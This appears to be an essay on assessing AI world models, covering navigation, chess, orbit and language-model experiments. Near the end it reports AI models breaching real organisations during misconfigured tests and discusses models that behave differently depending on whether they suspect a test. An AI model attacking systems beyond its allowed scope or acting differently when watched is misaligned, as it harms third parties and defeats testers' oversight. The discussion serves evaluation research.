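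In a maze with a single exit, a square's value may depend only on how many steps it is from the exit. If so, two equally distant squares have the same value, and you can't tell from a move's value which of them it leads to. *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method, makes use of this by letting its model predict the wrong state as long as that state has the right value for the goal.

If every square had a different value and every move had only one possible result, one goal would be enough, because a move's value would identify the square it leads to. When results depend on chance, one goal may not be enough, because a move worth 5 might always lead to a square worth 5 or be equally likely to lead to squares worth 10 and 0. Letcher and colleagues prove that having as many goals as states is enough even then, if the goals' rewards are sufficiently varied.

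They often needed fewer goals in practice. In a small grid of four rooms, they recovered an almost perfect world model from an agent trained on one goal when each move always had the same result. They used four goals when wind affected the agent's moves, and 20 when the agent could also be teleported to another square. In another experiment, they recovered a world model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated robot arm to particular positions. New policies trained entirely inside that model could make the arm turn at chosen speeds, although the original goals did not involve speed.

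In both lines of research, a model must be more accurate when it serves more purposes. Each new value function adds an equation that the model must satisfy, and each new choice between goals narrows the range for some probability. Training a small, false model for one task can save a lot of effort, but one should test it again before using it for another, even if the environment hasn't changed. For example, the robot's model of the door did no harm until room A became worth more than room B.

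## Assessing AI systems with inaccurate or incoherent world models

The robot with the wrong probabilities for its door relied on a false model but could not represent that the model was false. Its programmers might have known. For example, people who train a value-equivalent model expect it to misdescribe things that don't affect the plan. So the question whether someone may rely on a hypothesis she believes false usually arises for the people who build or use an AI system. They are in the same position as an engineer who uses Duke's equations, which describe an aircraft over a flat Earth.

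### Whether a language model can have false beliefs

The question also arises for the AI system itself if it has beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because it is not subject to any such standard.

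They argue that a language model that has only learned to predict how text continues is more like the toaster, even if it contains a representation of the world. A false belief is defective, whatever its benefits. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. The internal states of a text predictor, however, work properly if they help to predict text. A model trained only on medieval astronomy books, for example, might predict them best by representing the sun as circling the Earth. That representation would be false but not a fault in a predictor of those books, so on this view it isn't a belief.

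Companies usually train their chatbots further by having people rate answers and adjusting the model towards those that score well. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the standard for the model's internal states, and those states can become beliefs. They conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. They also propose a way to read a model's credences from the probabilities it assigns to the next word. If they are right, a suitably trained forecasting model that gives both an event and its negation a probability of 0.6 is irrational as well as inaccurate.

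One difficulty is that raters reward what they think is true, so if most of them share a misconception, the training will favour repeating it. The argument about text predictors would then seem to apply again, with the raters' approval in place of the text. A defender could reply that children also learn from teachers who praise some false answers, yet still have beliefs. This reply has some force, but the defender must also explain why the child's state is correct only if it is true, whatever the teacher approves, and whether the same holds for a language model's state.

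Someone can decide whether to use a system without deciding whether it believes anything. A delivery company, for example, can check whether a navigation program gets its vans to the right address.

### Why correct next steps prove little

A common test of a system's world model is whether its next step is always possible. For example, researchers might give a game-playing program the moves so far and check that its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show that a program can nearly always pass this test without tracking the game at all. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random every time, and keeps no record of the game, will almost always make a legal move because the columns have room until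 late in the game.

Its move is illegal only if the column is already full. A column can contain any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so it is full in one case out of 1,001. The share of possible boards on which no column is full is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal on each of those boards, so the program outputs a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards, even though it has no information about any of them.

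A tester could expose the program by checking more than one move ahead. Suppose the first column has three spaces left on one board and four on another. The same next moves are legal on both, but players can drop four more discs into that column only on the second board. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s generalises this. If a world has finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, then for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. The sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

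Vafa and colleagues base two tests on this theorem. The compression test checks whether the model treats two sequences of moves that lead to the same state as equivalent, allowing the same continuations after both. The distinction test checks whether the model distinguishes two sequences that lead to different states, by identifying the continuations that are legal after only one of them. The random Connect-4 program treats every board alike, so it passes the compression test but scores zero on the distinction test.

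### A model of Manhattan's streets

They applied these tests to models that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. The true street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where a street runs from one intersection to the next. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated turn-by-turn routes between intersections, and trained models to predict the next turn. One model learned from the shortest routes, and another learned from routes that wandered at random, with about 40 times as much data.

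Both models did extremely well at ordinary navigation. Nearly all their turns were possible, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest available. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that kept the destination within reach. The table compares the two models.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
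|---|---|---|
| Next turn is possible | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of distinguishing continuations found) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid trips without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |
| Valid trips, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips that long would include at least one. About 30 per cent of trips failed, so a single detour seems usually to have been enough to make the first model fail. Its training data had the same kind of gap as the pneumonia records. The training routes never left the shortest path, so they contained almost nothing about how to recover from a wrong turn.

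The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied, adding a false street only when no real one fit the directions. The map for the model trained on random routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check that random errors couldn't explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

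The model whose impossible map Vafa and colleagues display handled detours well, although they present the map and the failures under detours as parts of one problem. It treated one situation as two different ones in half of the compression tests, yet it completed 97 per cent of its trips when half its turns were detours. An incoherent world model can therefore be adequate for driving around road closures, though it would be a bad source for a street map.

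They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on artificially generated games passed both tests and kept playing legally when the researchers replaced some of its moves, while one trained on championship games failed the tests and immediately began making illegal moves. They also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. "Ann is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" leaves the same possibilities open as "Cal is in seat 3 and Ben is next to Cal", so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one complete answer but scored only 21 per cent on compression, which shows that it could work out a full arrangement without consistently tracking which arrangements were still possible.

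### Predicting orbits without finding the force

A model can also predict very accurately and give absurd answers to a closely related question. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses. Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force,

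F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To see whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force on each planet. They then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different nonsensical formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, so the force on a planet would be the same wherever it was. The same search method recovered Newton's law from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the failure wasn't due to the search method.

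This test shows how the model adapts to a new task, and its original task never required forces. An astronomer who only wants to know where a planet will be next month could still rely on the model. The same study found that Othello models trained to draw the board often drew the wrong board but got the legal moves right. As with value equivalence, the models had kept roughly what their task needed. Models that kept more information about the board also did better when trained on new questions about it, such as which colour had more pieces.

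Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the missing force to choices the researchers made in training. The 2025 study had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and represented each interval to the orbit model as a separate symbol rather than a number. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. The model learned only roughly how the intervals were ordered, so it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from imperfect ones.

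Even then, whether the force appeared depended on how much of the past the model could see. If Δt is a short time step, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is position and a is acceleration. The last two positions supply everything except the acceleration, which comes from gravity. A model that sees only two positions therefore has to work out something equivalent to the force. A model that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The researchers found just this. They could read the force from the two-position model's internal states almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, and the shape of the ellipse from the 100-position model's with an R² of about 0.998.

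The model that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because noise in any one position affected it less. It was therefore the better choice for forecasting an undisturbed orbit, even though it lacked Newton's law. But if a spacecraft fired its engine, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would be wrong, while two positions recorded after the engine stopped would be enough to calculate the new course. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model built on forces would work better in unfamiliar cases like this, though they call this speculation. They also used a simpler set-up than the 2025 study, with a single time step.

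### Searching for failures in chess

Finding a quantity in a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it. Chess experiments by Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, make this a serious concern. They trained 24 fairly small models to predict chess moves from game records. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary test games.

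The researchers then had another program play White against each model, always choosing the legal move that led the model to assign the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models could always avoid illegal moves. A model with 99.75 per cent accuracy and independent errors would get through 70 replies without a mistake about 84 per cent of the time, but the opponent forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against a model trained on ten million random games. That model's errors were rare in ordinary play because it seldom reached the positions that caused them.

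The same opponent succeeded far less often against a model trained on 16 million human games, in just under 40 per cent of games, but those games began with openings from the model's own training data. After 20 random opening moves the figure rose to 67 per cent, and after 60 it was 86 per cent. Models that learn from good players mostly see sensible positions and tend to steer the game back towards them, which made this model look more reliable than it was. Many of the models also became suddenly unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess don't change at that point.

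Balogh and Jelasity also trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the position of the pieces from each model's internal states. They then chose White's moves to make the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. For one model trained on random games, only 14 per cent of the illegal moves that followed would have been legal on the board the probe had read. The other 86 per cent were illegal on that board too, so the model's internal states held enough information to rule them out. A correct board inside the system is therefore weak evidence that its moves depend on that board. For the same reason, the orbit results don't prove that either model calculates with the quantities the researchers found.

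### Whether newer language models do better

Most of these experiments used small models trained for one task, and the language models in the seating puzzles date from 2024 or earlier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, tested eight recent language models on a different task, keeping a simulated world running. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. A model might show both people at the open gate but omit the step where the courier hands over the card. The final scene would look right even though the guard had no card to open the gate with.

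On nine cases that all eight models attempted, they completed between 69 and 81 per cent of the required items, but satisfied only 51 to 74 per cent of the required relations between events, such as one event causing another or coming before it. The models did worse when they had to construct more of the world themselves. The average score for causal relations fell from 68 per cent in the easiest version to 36 per cent in the hardest. (Another language model decided which events had taken place, so some of these judgements may be wrong.)

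In a separate set of tests, the models predicted how a world would change, and a program scored their predictions exactly. The scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect both false predictions and missed changes. Without feedback, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.72 when they had explicit rules, and between 0.03 and 0.15 when they had only a loose description of the rules. With the same loose descriptions, they scored between 0.16 and 0.53 when they also chose actions and saw the true result after each one, and the scores hardly fell as the episode went on. But no model scored above 0.23 when it had to predict the state of the world 48 time units ahead.

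So these systems could keep track of a changing world much better than they could predict it. A company might sensibly use one to update a warehouse plan after every delivery, but not to set the whole week's schedule on Monday. The results don't establish the limits of current AI, since Chen and colleagues tested none of Anthropic's Claude models and several of those they did test were smaller, cheaper versions. The scores also don't measure how much language models have improved since GPT-4 attempted the seating puzzles, because the tasks are different.

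### When a system must judge whether its situation is real

Developers often test AI systems in simulated environments, so a system may have to act without knowing whether its actions have real effects. Mistakes about this can do serious harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

A breach alone doesn't show how a model represented its situation. The model might treat a real company's computers as part of a simulation. It might represent them as real but treat attacking them as allowed by the test. Or it might pursue its task without representing whether they are real or simulated. Only the first case involves a mistake about whether the situation is real. Better judgement about simulations would not help in the second case, where the model needs clearer limits on what it may attack.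 Testers can also have false beliefs, such as believing they have sealed off a system that can still reach the internet.

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to behave. It asks Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal when an obstacle, such as a refused permission, blocks a task. Claude should consider what would be at stake if the situation were real, and err on the side of caution.

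The doctor's threshold for treating an unlikely infection helps explain why this can be rational. Suppose abandoning an attack does 1 unit of harm, because the testers learn less, and attacking a real company does 1,000. The model should then hold back whenever its credence that the company is real is above 0.001. If one test in 500 has a fault that exposes real computers, and nothing inside the test reveals the fault, the model's credence should be about 0.002, so it should hold back even though it is 99.8 per cent confident that nothing it attacks is real. Across 5,000 such tests, a model that always went ahead would attack about ten real targets.

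A model can follow the advice without using "this is real" as a premise, just as a householder can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Suppose a message in a simulated power station warns that there will be an explosion unless the model switches off a safety system. A model that took the message at face value might switch it off. The cautious response is to leave the system on and alert a person. This does little harm if the emergency is invented, and it is often sensible if the emergency is real, since the message could still be mistaken or dishonest.

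A model could redo the calculation each time, but it would need a reliable credence. The statistician who watched a fair coin became sure of a false hypothesis at odds of a million to one, and a model that has met thousands of simulated companies might become just as sure that the next one is simulated. A general policy of caution gives some protection against such overconfidence and also helps testers. If a model behaved well only when it thought its actions were real, testers could learn little from obvious tests about how it behaves elsewhere, and if it behaved well only when it suspected a test, its test results would mislead them.

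A model so cautious that it refuses every simulated attack prevents its developers from finding out what it could do. They can reduce this problem by listing the computers it may attack and letting it ask about any others. They should also cut off its access to real computers, so that the test stays safe even if the model's judgement fails.

### What an assessment should state

An assessment should begin with the tasks it covers. A delivery company can use the claim "On trips without detours, 99 per cent of its routes were valid", but "The model knows Manhattan" is too vague to help. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) roughly classifies such claims by whether a system predicts one step, can simulate the results of a series of actions, or revises its own model when predictions fail. Even these categories are broad, since the orbit model could continue an orbit for many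 steps but could not give the force at any of them.

The assessment should also report what happens when conditions change, especially when someone acts on the model's output. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, recommend evidence on how models that simulate the world respond to interventions, how often they break known constraints, and how well an agent performs when it uses them to choose its actions. A medical model breaks such a constraint if it predicts that a tumour will shrink for no reason. Chen and Zhu report that scores for realistic video are poor guides to success in planning. They also say that researchers have no agreed general measure of whether a model gets physics or causes right, so an assessor has to choose constraints that matter for the intended use.

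Next, she should say how large the errors can be and what kind of limit she has found. A navigation program's failure rate on randomly chosen trips does not apply to trips chosen to make it fail, as the chess experiments show. A warehouse with no hostile users might need only the rate for random trips, while a service open to the public also needs the rate for trips chosen to cause failures. The theorem about general agents gives a different kind of limit, but only for agents that have shown they can achieve a wide range of goals.

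Finally, she should find out whether the system, or something attached to it, can detect when its model is wrong. The chess results suggest that a checker could do this by comparing each move with the board that the probe reads. Suppose a model makes 100 illegal moves in 100,000, and the checker catches 86 of them but also rejects 1 per cent of the legal moves. It would raise 999 false alarms, nearly 12 for every illegal move it caught. That would be acceptable if an alarm only made the model choose another move, but not if a person had to investigate each one.

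A system that revises its model after a failure may become more accurate, but it is no longer quite the system the assessor tested, so its earlier results may not hold. If a navigation program learns a new road layout from a week of detours, the company should repeat the tests on ordinary trips before relying on the program again.
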